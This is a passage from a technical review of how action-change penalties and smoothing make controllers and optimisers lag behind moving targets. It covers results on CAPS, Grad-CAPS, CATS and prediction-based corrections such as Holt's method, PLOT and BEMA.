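Sahu and colleagues attribute the deterioration largely to lag, but noise explains it better here. Each gradient goes on to influence later steps, so in total it moves the parameters by $\eta/(1-\beta)$ times its size. Under steady drift, momentum supplies a fraction $\beta$ of each move and the gradient only has to supply the rest. The lag is therefore

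$$e=\frac{(1-\beta)v}{\eta m},$$

which is *smaller* than without momentum at the same $\eta$. The noise grows by about $1/(1-\beta)$, as it would with a larger step.

These two effects reproduce the table closely for a curvature of 1 and a steady drift of 0.01 per step. The paper describes the target's steps as random in direction, but with independent random steps, SGD's error in the first row would be about 0.26. In the first row SGD is too slow, so momentum helps by speeding it up. In the last three rows SGD is already fast enough, and momentum mainly adds noise. The difference nearly disappears when the two methods are compared at equal $\eta/(1-\beta)$. Momentum of 0.9 with $\eta=0.01$ has an error of 2.36, compared with about 2.6 for SGD with $\eta=0.1$.

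Momentum delays the response to a jump, even when $\eta/(1-\beta)$ is the same. With curvature 1 and no noise, SGD with $\eta=0.1$ covers half the distance in 7 steps. Momentum of 0.9 with $\eta=0.01$ takes 13 steps and then overshoots by 15 per cent. The lower bound by Sahu and colleagues also relies on a target that stays still between abrupt changes. Their case against momentum is therefore strongest for targets that change suddenly.

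The right memory length also depends on how often useful data arrive. Chen and colleagues study a network that learns several tasks, some of them rare. They derive that the momentum's memory should be much longer than the typical wait between examples of a task, but much shorter than the time the network takes to change noticeably. Rare tasks that change slowly therefore need a long memory, but that memory would respond too slowly in directions that change quickly.

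### Real costs and substitutes for a filter

When the sensors improve, a change penalty that stands in for a noise filter should shrink, but one that reflects wear should stay the same, because each movement still wears the machine as much as before.

Suppose an engineer sets $r=9.5$ for a target with $s=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$, then installs sensors with a tenth of the noise. The best $r$ is now 0.62, which gives a typical error of 0.079. With the old penalty, the typical error falls only from 0.31 to 0.21. That is twice the error of the raw readings, and nearly all of it comes from lag. A smaller penalty is also better when readings are more frequent. By Khodadadian's formulas, averaging eight independent readings per step doubles the tuned $\alpha$ and cuts the guaranteed squared error to a quarter.

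Often an agent has both reasons to lag: it is penalised for changing its action, and its observations of the target are noisy. With quadratic penalties, the planning rule derived earlier depends only on the expected target, so the agent can estimate the target first and then decide how far to move. If the target follows a random walk, the agent updates its estimate of the target's position using the Kalman gain, then moves its action toward that estimate by the fraction of the gap that the planning rule gives. If the target starts to drift unexpectedly, the estimate lags behind the target and the action lags behind the estimate, so the two lags add.

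When the real penalty ratio is 9, the planner's effective ratio is 2.54. The table shows the agent's delay behind such a drift at these ratios when it believes the target is a random walk with $s=0.1$.

| Sensor noise $\sigma$ | Delay from filtering (steps) | Delay from the real cost (steps) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 12.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

An engineer who keeps the noise filter separate from the penalty on action changes can shorten the filter's delay without affecting the delay from the penalty. Many learned controllers instead use a single hand-tuned penalty to cover wear, jitter and sensor noise together. The engineer can't tell from its weight alone how much of it was there for the noise, so they have to retune it after changing the sensors.

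## What do experiments with learned controllers show?

An engineer who trains a controller by reinforcement learning adds a change penalty to the training objective instead of writing a smoothing rule, and a neural network learns how to move. Whether the network lags behind the target depends on where the penalty enters the objective and on what the network can observe. Change penalties seem to do more harm when the controller has to follow a motion set by someone else than when it can choose its own pace.

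### Two places to put the penalty

The traditional method is to subtract the penalty from the reward, as in the walking robot described at the start. A controller trained this way should come to resemble the planning agent, but it needs its previous action as an input, because the size of the penalty depends on that action. Designers can add the previous action to the observations.

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced another method, which they call CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness). It leaves the reward alone and penalises the policy network's outputs directly. If $\pi(s)$ is the action that the network outputs in state $s$, training maximises

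$$J-\lambda_T\,\lVert\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\rVert-\lambda_S\,\lVert\pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\rVert ,$$

where $J$ is the usual objective. The temporal term, with weight $\lambda_T$, compares the outputs at two successive states. The spatial term, with weight $\lambda_S$, compares the outputs at a state and at a randomly perturbed copy of it, $\bar s_t$, which makes the network less sensitive to noise.

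Mysore and colleagues argue that a penalty in the reward affects the network only indirectly, through a learned estimate of future reward that may be wrong. The CAPS terms act directly on the network's outputs.

### Responding less instead of later

The myopic agent lags because its action is an average of past targets. A policy that receives only the current target can't compute that average, since it has no record of earlier targets or of its own last action. It can reduce the temporal term only by varying its output less as the target varies.

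Suppose the target swings as $\theta_t=A\cos(\omega t)$ and the policy outputs $G\theta_t$. With a squared penalty, the average cost over a cycle is

$$\frac{A^2}{4}\left[m(1-G)^2+2\lambda(1-\cos\omega)\,G^2\right],$$

which is smallest at

$$G=\frac{1}{1+2r(1-\cos\omega)} .$$

The output is a fixed multiple of the current target, so it has no phase lag. The table compares this policy with the myopic agent for $r=9$. The error is the amplitude of $\theta_t-x_t$ as a share of $A$.

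| Cycle length (steps) | Myopic agent: gain | Delay | Error | Memoryless policy: gain | Delay | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.995 | 9.0 | 0.09 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 60 | 0.71 | 7.0 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 1.7 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.97 |

Memory wouldn't help the policy at a single frequency it has trained on, because the policy's gain there already equals that of the best path in hindsight.

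Memory matters when the target mixes slow and fast movement. In one example, the target swings 10 degrees either way over a 600-step cycle and also jitters by 1 degree either way at every step. The memoryless policy receives only the sum of the two movements. The best proportional policy multiplies both by 0.59, so it falls about 4 degrees short at the peak of the slow swing and still passes on more than half the jitter. The myopic agent reproduces 99.5 per cent of the slow swing, nine steps late, and passes on about 5 per cent of the jitter. After a jump, the memoryless policy responds fully in one step and then stays short of the target, like the earlier agent with a fixed anchor.

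A policy without memory can still produce a delay, because the position it controls carries over from one step to the next. Mysore and colleagues built a simple task in which the agent observes the gap between a goal and its current position, and its action moves the position. If the policy outputs a fraction $k$ of the gap, the position follows the goal by exponential smoothing with $\alpha=k$. A smaller $k$ therefore makes the position lag further behind a drifting goal. With $k=0.5$, it trails by the distance the goal moves in one step.

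In that task, the penalty helped. Agents trained without it learned to push almost as hard as they could in one direction or the other, so they kept oscillating around the goal. Agents trained with CAPS came close to the ideal response, which is an output equal to the gap.

A policy that receives its previous action, or a history of observations, can learn exponential smoothing. It can then treat slow and fast movement differently, but it can also lag behind the target.

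### Following a command

Mysore and colleagues also tested CAPS on a real quadrotor drone, which has to rotate at the rates a pilot commands. They compared it with a conventional feedback controller (PID) and with the best controller from Neuroflight, an earlier learned system that relied on an elaborate reward to achieve smoothness. The figures for the penalised controllers are averages over ten training runs.

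| Controller | Mean error in flight (degrees per second) | Current (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| Neuroflight | 5.2 | 22.9 |
| Temporal term only | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| Spatial term only | 14.9 | 4.6 |
| Both terms (CAPS) | 9.3 | 4.9 |

CAPS used 79 per cent less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79 per cent higher. Mysore and colleagues considered that error acceptable for flight. All their CAPS controllers could fly, whereas most Neuroflight controllers could not. Using the spatial term alone gave the largest error, probably because it weakens the response to every change in the state, including changes in the pilot's command. The mean error doesn't show whether the drone responded late or too weakly.

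In the simple goal-tracking task, filtering the output of an already trained network with an exponential moving average caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and another type of filter caused a complete loss of control. The network had learned to control a system that responds at once, and the filter changed how that system responded. Although a change penalty and a filter have the same effect in the basic model, a learned controller can adapt to a penalty during training but not to a filter added afterwards.

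Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024) come closer to testing the lag itself in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent must follow a square wave or a cosine wave, and its reward is minus its distance from the next target point. They compare the temporal term of CAPS with their own method, Grad-CAPS, which penalises differences between successive *changes* of action, so a steady movement carries no penalty. Roughly speaking, Grad-CAPS also divides by the total movement, so the agent can't lower the penalty just by making every movement smaller.

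| Training | Reward, square wave | Reward, cosine wave | Action change per step, square | Action change per step, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −14.3 | −16.6 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| CAPS | −18.6 | −20.7 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAPS | −14.3 | −14.2 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The total error with CAPS was 30 per cent larger than the unpenalised agent's on the square wave and 25 per cent larger on the cosine wave. Grad-CAPS matched the unpenalised agent on the square wave and outperformed it on the cosine wave, where the unpenalised agent zigzagged around the target.

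A further experiment varied the penalty weight from 0.05 to 3.0. With CAPS, agents with low weights tracked better but zigzagged more, while agents with high weights no longer reproduced the waves well. Grad-CAPS agents tracked about equally well at every weight. The agent observes its own position and its distance from the target. If that position is its last output, as seems likely, the agent has the memory it needs to smooth its actions, so the CAPS agents may have lagged the target, moved too little, or both.

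### A humanoid that imitates fast movements

In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues at XPENG Robotics (2026) tested smoothness penalties on a much larger problem. They trained a controller to make a simulated 80 kg humanoid robot reproduce recorded human movements, using 55,482 clips, or about 176 hours of motion. A trial fails if at any moment the robot's height is off by 20 centimetres, its heading by 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), or any key body part by 50 centimetres.

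The baseline is a reimplementation of SONIC, an existing training recipe with several smoothness and effort penalties in the reward. The other three versions drop these penalties. One puts nothing in their place, and the other two add a loss on the policy's outputs, which is the temporal term of CAPS in one and a second-difference loss based on Grad-CAPS in the other. All four versions used the same tracking rewards and training data. The ordinary test motions are a random 10-hour sample from a public collection. The hard ones are 227 clips with more turning, bending, squatting and picking up of objects. Action rate is the mean squared difference between successive actions.

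| Smoothing method | Success, ordinary motions | Success, hard motions | Mean position error, hard motions | Action rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties in the reward | 98.18% | 91.81% | 70.4 mm | 0.54 |
| None | 99.46% | 95.33% | 66.7 mm | 1.46 |
| CAPS loss | 98.75% | 93.30% | 66.6 mm | 0.85 |
| Grad-CAPS loss | 98.95% | 93.39% | 69.2 mm | 0.56 |

Removing the penalties cut the failure rate from 1.8 to 0.5 per cent on ordinary motions and from 8.2 to 4.7 per cent on hard ones. But it also nearly tripled the action rate, and Jiang and colleagues consider the controller unfit for a real robot. Much of the added movement was jitter. The share of the action signal's power between 8 and 25 cycles per second rose from 0.9 to 6.3 per cent, and this high-frequency component was larger on 4,309 of 4,319 clips.

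Jiang and colleagues removed the penalties on changes in action and torque together with those on torque, joint speed and joint acceleration, so these results don't isolate the effect of the change penalty. A penalty on joint speed discourages fast movement even when that movement is steady, so it could account for some of the failures on its own.

The version with the CAPS loss comes closer to isolating the effect, because it differs from the unpenalised version only in that loss. The loss cut the action rate by 42 per cent and lowered success on hard motions by 2 percentage points. The mean position error hardly changed, which suggests that the robot did not trail its target throughout. More likely, the loss weakened the robot's response at a few critical moments, such as the push-off for a jump, when a slightly weak response can make it fall.

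Removing the reward penalties increased success. Using Grad-CAPS instead kept about half of that gain, with almost the same action rate as under the penalties. It therefore seems possible to suppress jitter while harming tracking less than the original penalties did.

**Fast and slow motions.** If lag caused the failures, removing the penalties should help most on fast motions. Jiang and colleagues selected 1,000 training clips of fast movements, such as running and jumping, and 1,000 of movements that depend on balance, such as standing on one leg.

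| Motions | Success with penalties | Success without | Mean position error with penalties | Mean position error without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 96.41% | 98.75% | 80.2 mm | 75.8 mm |
| Balance | 90.60% | 93.61% | 86.7 mm | 81.0 mm |

Removing the penalties prevented 65 per cent of the failures on fast motions and 32 per cent of those on balance motions, which fits the prediction. But the failure rate fell by slightly more percentage points on balance motions, and their position error also improved slightly more. A slow target needs little lag correction, but keeping balance may require quick corrections to the robot's own sway, which the penalties also discourage.

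Jiang and colleagues trained an expert controller with the Grad-CAPS loss. On the fast clips, it succeeded 98.35 per cent of the time with a mean error of 75.6 mm, both close to the unpenalised controller's results.

The controllers' observations also make a simple delay less likely. All of the controllers receive ten frames of the reference motion. If these include upcoming frames, a controller can plan ahead, and the earlier formula for a foreseen drift applies. Jiang and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99, so with $r=9$ the predicted lag would be only $0.09v$. Even with full foresight, the best path still undershoots any quick swing of the target, so a high kick could be too low without being late.

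Some of the controllers trained without reward penalties also swayed slowly, and increasing the weight of the CAPS or Grad-CAPS loss didn't stop this. The formula for the gain suggests this is because a slow sway involves very small changes from one step to the next, so a penalty on those changes barely affects it.

The final controller combines what one general and two specialised controllers learned, then trains further without smoothness penalties in the reward. It reaches 99.26 per cent on ordinary motions and 94.89 per cent on hard ones, with an action rate of 1.03. All these figures come from simulation. Jiang and colleagues note that their version of SONIC may perform worse than the original does on its intended robot.

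### Strong smoothing without a loss of reward

*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite. Its method, CATS, uses only the temporal term and squares the difference. The term's weight rises linearly from zero to its final value during training, so that the controller can learn what earns reward before it has to move smoothly.

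The experiments with CATS used five standard simulated tasks. In three of them, a body with four legs (Ant), one leg (Hopper) or two legs (Walker) earns reward for moving forward. The other two are landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum. The experiments used two training algorithms, PPO and SAC, with ten training runs for each combination. In the table, return is the total reward, and roughness measures the high-frequency content of the actions. Each cell gives the value without a penalty, then with CATS.

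| Task | Return, PPO | Roughness, PPO | Return, SAC | Roughness, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1411 → 2973 | 1.46 → 0.13 | 3656 → 4251 | 2.29 → 0.56 |
| Hopper | 2658 → 3002 | 1.16 → 0.22 | 2656 → 3046 | 1.51 → 0.26 |
| Walker | 3510 → 4071 | 1.68 → 0.41 | 4189 → 4714 | 1.27 → 0.42 |
| Lander | 221 → 227 | 0.21 → 0.19 | 276 → 278 | 0.42 → 0.20 |
| Pendulum | −218 → −184 | 0.47 → 0.34 | −149.3 → −149.0 | 0.98 → 0.29 |

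Roughness fell by 63 per cent on average, and the average return didn't fall in any of the ten comparisons. The gains in return are less certain, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap in every case except Ant with PPO.

Ahn and colleagues also found no loss partly because of how they chose the penalty weight. For each task they took the smoothest setting whose average return stayed above the lower end of the unpenalised controller's confidence interval. This rules out a large loss wherever such a setting exists. The result therefore shows that a designer who tunes the weight can make control much smoother on these tasks with little or no loss of return, but it does not show that every weight is harmless.

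**Why the temporal term also reduces sensitivity to noise.** Ahn and colleagues prove that the temporal term flattens the policy more widely than its definition suggests. Suppose that two different states can lead to the same next state. The penalty pulls the action in each of them towards the action in that next state, and so pulls them towards each other. If $L_T$ is the mean squared difference between actions at successive states, and $L_S$ is the mean squared difference between actions at two states that share a next state, then

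$$L_S\le 2L_T .$$

For a fixed next state, the mean squared distance of the preceding actions from a point is smallest when that point is their average. Their variance is therefore at most their mean squared distance from the next action. The mean squared difference between two independent draws of these actions is twice their variance, which gives the bound.

When nearby states tend to lead to the same next states, the policy becomes less sensitive to small errors in its observations, even without a spatial term. Ahn and colleagues added noise to the observations in Hopper and Walker, and CATS was smoother and earned a higher return than the unpenalised controller at every noise level. At the highest level in Hopper with SAC, CATS had a return of 1,846, compared with 1,114 for the unpenalised controller. This is consistent with a policy that responds less to any change in its observations,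 which helps when much of that change is noise.

**The effect of raising the weight gradually.** A change penalty may do some of its harm during learning. For Ant with SAC, Ahn and colleagues also applied the final weight from the start. The return was 2,572, which is 30 per cent below that of the unpenalised controller, whereas raising the weight gradually gave a return 16 per cent above it. However, the two versions also differed in smoothness, with a roughness of 0.29 for the fixed weight and 0.56 for the gradual one. For Hopper with PPO, the two versions were about equally smooth (0.21 and 0.22), and the gradual one had the higher return, 3,002 against 2,664, although the confidence intervals overlap.

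Gradually increasing the penalty weight gave a higher average return than fixing it at its final value or at half that value in five of six comparisons. An agent that has to move smoothly from the start of training may never discover the abrupt movements that earn the most reward. The basic model leaves out this effect because its agent always knows the target.

Ahn and colleagues trained controllers for a Franka robot arm in simulation and ran them on a real one. The arm had to move its end to a target position and hold it there for one second, or place a cube on a target. In simulation, the controllers with and without penalties succeeded at similar rates when the tolerance was 10 centimetres, but differences appeared on the real arm.

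| Controller | Held within 10 cm (36 targets) | Held within 5 cm (36 targets) | Cube placed (10 targets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 8.3% | 2.8% | 40% |
| CAPS | 50.0% | 0% | 60% |
| CATS | 72.2% | 16.7% | 50% |

The unpenalised arm oscillated so much that it couldn't stay near the target. The cube results differ by only one trial between neighbouring controllers, which is too little to show which method is better. The unpenalised controller is also a weak baseline, because Ahn and colleagues left out the reward penalties that engineers would normally use on such a robot.

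### Does the task explain the difference?

The humanoid, the drone and the wave-following agent all have to match a command at a given time, so their error rises at once if they respond late or too weakly. In Ant, Hopper and Walker, nobody prescribes where each leg should be at each moment, so the controller can change the target by choosing a naturally smooth gait instead of falling behind. The real arm's targets move only between trials, and holding still for a second rewards steadiness more than speed.

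The contrast is more likely to come from the task than from the form of the penalty. Reward penalties and output losses work differently, but in the humanoid experiment, success on hard motions fell even when the penalty was an output loss.

Results from Lee and colleagues complicate this explanation. In Half-Cheetah, a simulated body earns reward for running fast, with no commanded movement to follow. CAPS lowered its return by 22 per cent, from 13,060 to 10,126. Grad-CAPS kept the return at 13,092 but reduced the average change in action per step by only 10 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for CAPS. A task can therefore require rapid changes of action even without a command to follow. Lee and colleagues also fixed the penalty's weight at 1, while Ahn and colleagues tuned it for each task and raised it gradually.

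The same problem appears on a smaller scale in Pendulum, where Mysore and colleagues found that CAPS lowered the average return with three of four training algorithms. They attributed this to the agent reaching the goal more slowly. With SAC, the return fell from −140 to −166.

Applying the gradual penalty of CATS to the humanoid's motion-tracking task would directly test why the original penalty did harm. If success on fast motions stayed high at a low action rate, much of the harm would have come from learning under the penalty. If success fell, the motions would need quicker action changes than the penalty allows, and the designer would have to accept some roughness or vary the penalty's weight with the situation.

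### A penalty weight with no consistent effect

Performance doesn't always change smoothly with the penalty's weight. Singh and Singh (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Object Localization*, trained an agent to adjust the box an object detector draws around an object in an image. The reward included a penalty proportional to the size of the difference between successive adjustments, and the agent observed its previous adjustment. They measured accuracy by mean average precision, a standard score between 0 and 1.

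On everyday photographs, the agent scored 0.452 without a penalty. With a penalty, it scored 0.428 at a weight of 0.05, 0.437 at 0.10, 0.434 at 0.20, 0.408 at 0.50 and 0.422 at 0.70. On drone photographs, the weight of 0.10, the best of these on the first set, gave the lowest score, 0.143, and 0.70 gave the highest, 0.175. The detector alone scored higher than the agent on both sets, with 0.490 on the first and 0.189 on the second.

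Singh and Singh suggest that the best weight depends on how accurate the detector's first box is. Chance differences between training runs could also explain part of the pattern, since the paper reports only one score for each weight. Lag can explain very little of it, because the objects don't move and the trained agent makes only 1.0 to 1.2 adjustments per image on average. The penalty doesn't apply to the first adjustment, so the trained agent receives no penalty on most images. The penalty must affect the results mainly through training, where episodes can last up to 15 steps.

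An earlier version of their reward shows how large such training effects can be. It penalised departures from a constant-velocity path and directly rewarded overlap with the object. Together, these terms disrupted the agent's decision about when to stop, and the score on the first set fell to 0.035.

### The missing measurement

None of these five studies measures how many steps the agent lags at different penalty weights, so they don't test the prediction that the lag grows linearly with the weight. The wave experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closest because it varies the weight, but it reports rewards and plots of the paths rather than the lag.

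To measure the lag, an engineer could train the same controller with several penalty weights, have each version follow slow and fast sine waves, and record the amplitude and timing of its response. On slow waves, a myopic controller's delay should grow in proportion to the weight, while the delay of a planning controller that can't foresee the target should grow with the square root of the weight. A memoryless controller that sets its position directly should show a smaller response but no delay at any weight. The engineer would have to measure the commanded action and the body's movement separately, because the body can add its own delay.

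## Can the lag be reduced without giving up smoothness?

An agent following a steady drift moves at the same rate whether or not it lags, so an agent that knew the drift could remove the lag and still move just as smoothly. In practice the agent has to estimate how the target moves, and a wrong estimate causes overshoot, extra noise or both.

### Aiming ahead

The myopic agent trails whatever it aims at by $rv$, so it can correct for this by aiming $rv$ ahead. With an estimate $\hat v$ of the drift, the rule becomes

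$$x_t=x_{t-1}+\alpha(\theta_t+r\hat v-x_{t-1}),\qquad\text{with steady lag}\quad e=r(v-\hat v).$$

The lag is zero if the agent estimates the drift correctly. Otherwise, it is $r$ times the error in the estimate. For $r=9$ and a drift of 0.5 degrees per step, an agent with the correct estimate aims 4.5 degrees ahead. If it estimates the drift at 0.4, it ends up 0.9 degrees behind. The same rule follows from replacing the change penalty with $\frac\lambda2(x-x_{t-1}-\hat v)^2$, which penalises only departures from the expected movement.

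The obvious estimate is the target's latest movement, but it defeats the purpose. If the agent sees readings $y_t$ and sets $\hat v=y_t-y_{t-1}$, the rule simplifies to

$$x_t-y_t=q\,(x_{t-1}-y_{t-1}).$$

If drift is estimated from a single step, an agent that starts on its reading follows every later reading exactly, including the noise, so correcting for drift cancels all the smoothing. The drift estimate therefore has to be an average over many steps.

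Charles Holt, who had helped derive the factory's production rule, proposed a way to do this for forecasting in 1957. His method smooths the position and the trend together:

$$x_t=\alpha y_t+(1-\alpha)(x_{t-1}+b_{t-1}),\qquad b_t=b_{t-1}+g\,(x_t-x_{t-1}-b_{t-1}).$$

Here $b_t$ is the estimated movement per step, and $g$ is the weight on new evidence about that movement. Radar engineers use the same equations to track aircraft and call them the alpha–beta filter, where beta is $\alpha g$.

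If the target accelerates by $a$ per step, the trend estimate has to grow by $a$ at every step. The estimate changes by $\alpha g$ times the gap between the reading and the prediction, so that gap settles at $a/(\alpha g)$. The agent closes a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap, so it lags the target by $(1-\alpha)a/(\alpha g)$.

The table shows the effect of $g$ for $\alpha=0.1$ and readings with noise variance 1. Action rate is the mean squared movement that the noise causes.

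| Trend weight $g$ | Steady lag under drift | Largest lag after drift begins | Lag under acceleration | Overshoot after a jump | Noise variance left | Action rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain smoothing) | $9v$ | $9v$ | keeps growing | none | 0.053 | 0.0105 |
| 0.026 | 0 | $6.6v$ | about $340a$ | 13% | 0.064 | 0.0104 |
| 0.1 | 0 | $5.0v$ | $90a$ | 28% | 0.098 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0 | $2.3v$ | $9a$ | 60% | 0.51 | 0.054 |

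The trend correction works best in the second row, where $g$ is the largest value at which the agent's response doesn't oscillate. It removes the steady lag without adding jitter, and raises the noise variance by only about a fifth. For a drift of 0.1 per step, the typical error settles at 0.25, compared with 0.48 for the best plain smoother.

The correction is slow, though. It hardly reduces the lag in the first ten steps of a drift ($5.6v$, against $5.9v$ for plain smoothing), and the lag takes 83 steps to fall below $v$. The correction would therefore help little if the target changed direction every few dozen steps.

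If the target follows a random walk, it has no trend, so the agent extrapolates from chance movements. With random steps of 0.1, the typical error rises from 0.31 to 0.33 for a slow trend estimate ($g=0.026$) and to 0.75 for a fast one ($g=1$). A slow estimate therefore protects against drift while adding little error if there is none.

**Why the agent overshoots.** For a linear rule, the lag under drift is the sum of the gaps that a single jump of size $v$ leaves at all later steps. If the rule has no lag under drift, those gaps must add up to zero. When the agent can't foresee jumps and doesn't close the whole gap at once, the first gaps are positive, so some later ones must be negative, which means the agent overshoots after every jump.

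### Penalising the change of the change

A designer can also allow steady movement by penalising only changes in speed. The agent then minimises

$$\frac m2(x-\theta_t)^2+\frac\lambda2(x-2x_{t-1}+x_{t-2})^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\theta_t-x_t=r\,(x_t-2x_{t-1}+x_{t-2}).$$

The bracket on the right is the agent's acceleration. Under steady drift it is zero, so the lag is zero too. If the target accelerates by $a$ per step, the lag is $ra$.

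Solving for $x_t$ gives Holt's rule with $g=1$, in which the agent takes its own last movement as the trend. The last row of the table therefore describes this penalty with $r=9$, and its weaknesses are large. After a jump, the gap is a combination of powers of the roots of $(1+r)z^2-2rz+r=0$, which are

$$z=\frac{r\pm i\sqrt r}{1+r}.$$

Complex roots mean oscillation. For an agent that starts at rest on the target, the gap after $k$ moves is

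$$e_k=J\left(\frac{r}{1+r}\right)^{k/2}\cos(k\varphi),\qquad\tan\varphi=\frac1{\sqrt r}.$$

With $r=9$ and a 10-degree jump, the joint passes its target at the fifth step, reaches 16.0 degrees at the ninth, and swings back to 6.4 degrees at the nineteenth. It takes 81 steps to settle within 0.1 degrees of the target, compared with 44 under the ordinary penalty. A heavier penalty increases the overshoot, which is 86 per cent at $r=99$.

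The agent also amplifies some oscillations. Its gain peaks at $\sqrt{1+r}$, so with $r=9$ it more than triples a 20-step oscillation. When the target flips at every step, its gain is 0.027, compared with 0.053 under the ordinary penalty. But it still passes on a share $(1+2r)/(1+4r)$ of the noise variance, which never falls below one half, so the penalty mostly turns fast jitter into slow oscillation.

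Much of this overshoot occurs because the agent is myopic and builds up speed without accounting for the need to brake. A planning agent with $r=9$ that expects the target to stay still and doesn't discount the future overshoots by only 4 per cent. But when the target drifts unexpectedly, this agent trails it by $1.6v$, because it keeps preparing to stop. Planning ahead may help explain why Grad-CAPS, a loss of this type, tracked well in the robot experiments, where the controllers were trained to maximise long-run reward.

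### A model of the motion inside the controller

Under the ordinary penalty, which is zero when the agent is motionless, the agent has no lasting error if the target is still. The agent can follow a steadily drifting target without lasting error if the penalty is on the second difference, because that penalty is zero for steady movement. Control engineers call the general rule the internal model principle: a controller can follow a class of motions with no lasting error only if it contains a model that can generate those motions.

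The same method works for oscillation. An oscillation of frequency $\omega$ satisfies $x_t-2\cos(\omega)\,x_{t-1}+x_{t-2}=0$, so a designer can penalise the square of the left-hand side. The agent then follows an oscillation of that frequency exactly, however heavy the penalty. For a 60-step cycle and $r=9$, the ordinary penalty leaves an error of 67 per cent of the amplitude. If the designer assumes 60 steps but the true cycle is 50, the new penalty leaves an error of about 5 per cent.

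However, this model doesn't cover a target that stands still anywhere other than zero. If the target stops at 10 degrees, the agent stops 0.9 degrees short, an error the ordinary penalty would not cause. The designer would have to extend the model to cover both cases, and each extension gives the agent more ways to mistake noise for motion.

### Learning the motion from data

When the designer doesn't know how the target moves, the agent can fit a model of the target's motion while tracking it. *Predictive Linear Online Tracking for Unknown Targets* (Tsiamis, Karapetyan and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called PLOT. The method assumes that the target's next position is a linear function of its last few positions, which is true of straight lines and circles at constant speed. The function may change over time.

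At each step, PLOT updates its model of the target's motion by least squares, giving older data less weight, and predicts the target several steps ahead. It then plans over those predictions and carries out only the first action. The penalty applies to the control input. If that input is the agent's movement, the problem is the same as in the basic model, except that the target moves again before the agent's action takes effect.

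PLOT fits a separate predictor for each number of steps ahead. Applying a one-step predictor repeatedly would be simpler, but its errors can compound. If the fitted multiplier is 5 per cent too large, a prediction five steps ahead is 28 per cent too large.

Tsiamis and colleagues show that their method's regret over $T$ steps, relative to an agent that knows the whole path in advance, is at most of order $\sqrt{TV_T}$, or $\log T$ if that is larger. Here $V_T$ is the total change in the target's rule of motion. For a target circling at constant speed, $V_T$ is zero, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Bounds based on distance travelled don't guarantee this, because the distance grows with every step. To reach the stated rate, the designer has to know $V_T$ roughly, since it determines how fast the method should discard old data.

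In a simulation where the target's rule of motion changed abruptly at intervals, PLOT had the lowest regret of six methods. Tsiamis and colleagues also flew a small quadrotor along a figure of eight for 40 seconds, with the target's position arriving ten times a second. A standard controller without prediction visibly trailed the target, while PLOT stayed closer. They plot the two flight paths but don't give a number for the tracking error. They warn that PLOT may do worse than simpler methods when the target's motion has no regular pattern, because it fits a model to the motion anyway.

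**Predicting from past solutions.** Some learning algorithms have to track the best parameters as they change, using noisy data. In *A Regression-Based Prediction-Correction Method for Stochastic Time-Varying Optimization Problems* (Kamijima, Marumo and Takeda, 2025), the algorithm fits a line or curve to its last $n$ solutions, extends it by one step to predict the next solution, and then corrects the prediction with gradient steps on a fresh sample. The method has no change penalty and gets its smoothing from fitting many past solutions at once.

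With a line fitted through ten points, the prediction gives the latest solution a weight of 0.4, the seventh most recent a weight of zero and the oldest a weight of −0.2. The negative weights correct the lag of $5.5v$ that a flat average of the same points would have under drift. But the prediction is noisier. If the errors are independent, its noise variance is 0.47 times that of a single point, compared with 0.1 times for the flat average. With many points, a line has about four times the variance of a flat average, and a parabola about nine times.

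Kamijima and colleagues prove that the prediction error is of order $h^{k/(2k+1)}$, where $h$ is the time between samples and the target's path has a bounded $k$th derivative. They assume that the solutions from individual samples are right on average and that the correction step is accurate enough. Without prediction, the best earlier bound is of order $h^{1/3}$. Halving the time between samples cuts the bound by 21 per cent without prediction and by 24 per cent with a fitted line. Higher-order curves can't raise the reduction above 29 per cent.

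The tests used simulated regression problems with five parameters that followed a sum of two sine waves. At short sampling intervals, the line matched a more computationally intensive method that estimates the problem's curvature, and with an added penalty on large parameters it beat all the other methods tested. The parabola did slightly worse than the line in both cases because it amplifies noise more. The new method took 30 gradient steps per sample and the simplest alternative took one, so extra computation may explain some of the difference between them.

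### Correcting an average afterwards

Engineers who train neural networks often keep a running average of the weights, because the latest weights fluctuate with each batch of data. The average is steadier than the latest weights but lags behind them. In *EMA Without the Lag*, Block and Zhang (2025) correct this lag with BEMA, a bias-corrected exponential moving average.

The idea is easiest to see with one weight $w_t$, a fixed best value $\theta$ and a loss of curvature $m$. Each gradient step of size $\eta$ moves the weight by $\eta m(\theta-w_t)$ plus noise. Adding up $T$ steps and leaving out the noise gives

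$$w_T-w_0=\eta m\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(\theta-w_t)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\theta=\bar w+\frac{w_T-w_0}{\eta mT},$$

where $\bar w$ is the plain average of the weights. The total distance moved shows how strongly the gradients pulled on average, and therefore how far the average still is from the best value.

Suppose the weight starts at 0, the best value is 10 and $\eta m=0.1$. After ten steps the weight is 6.5 and the average is 3.5. The correction is $6.5/(0.1\times10)=6.5$, and adding it to the average gives exactly 10. For a continuous-time version with noise, Block and Zhang prove that the corrected average has the smallest mean squared error of any unbiased estimate.

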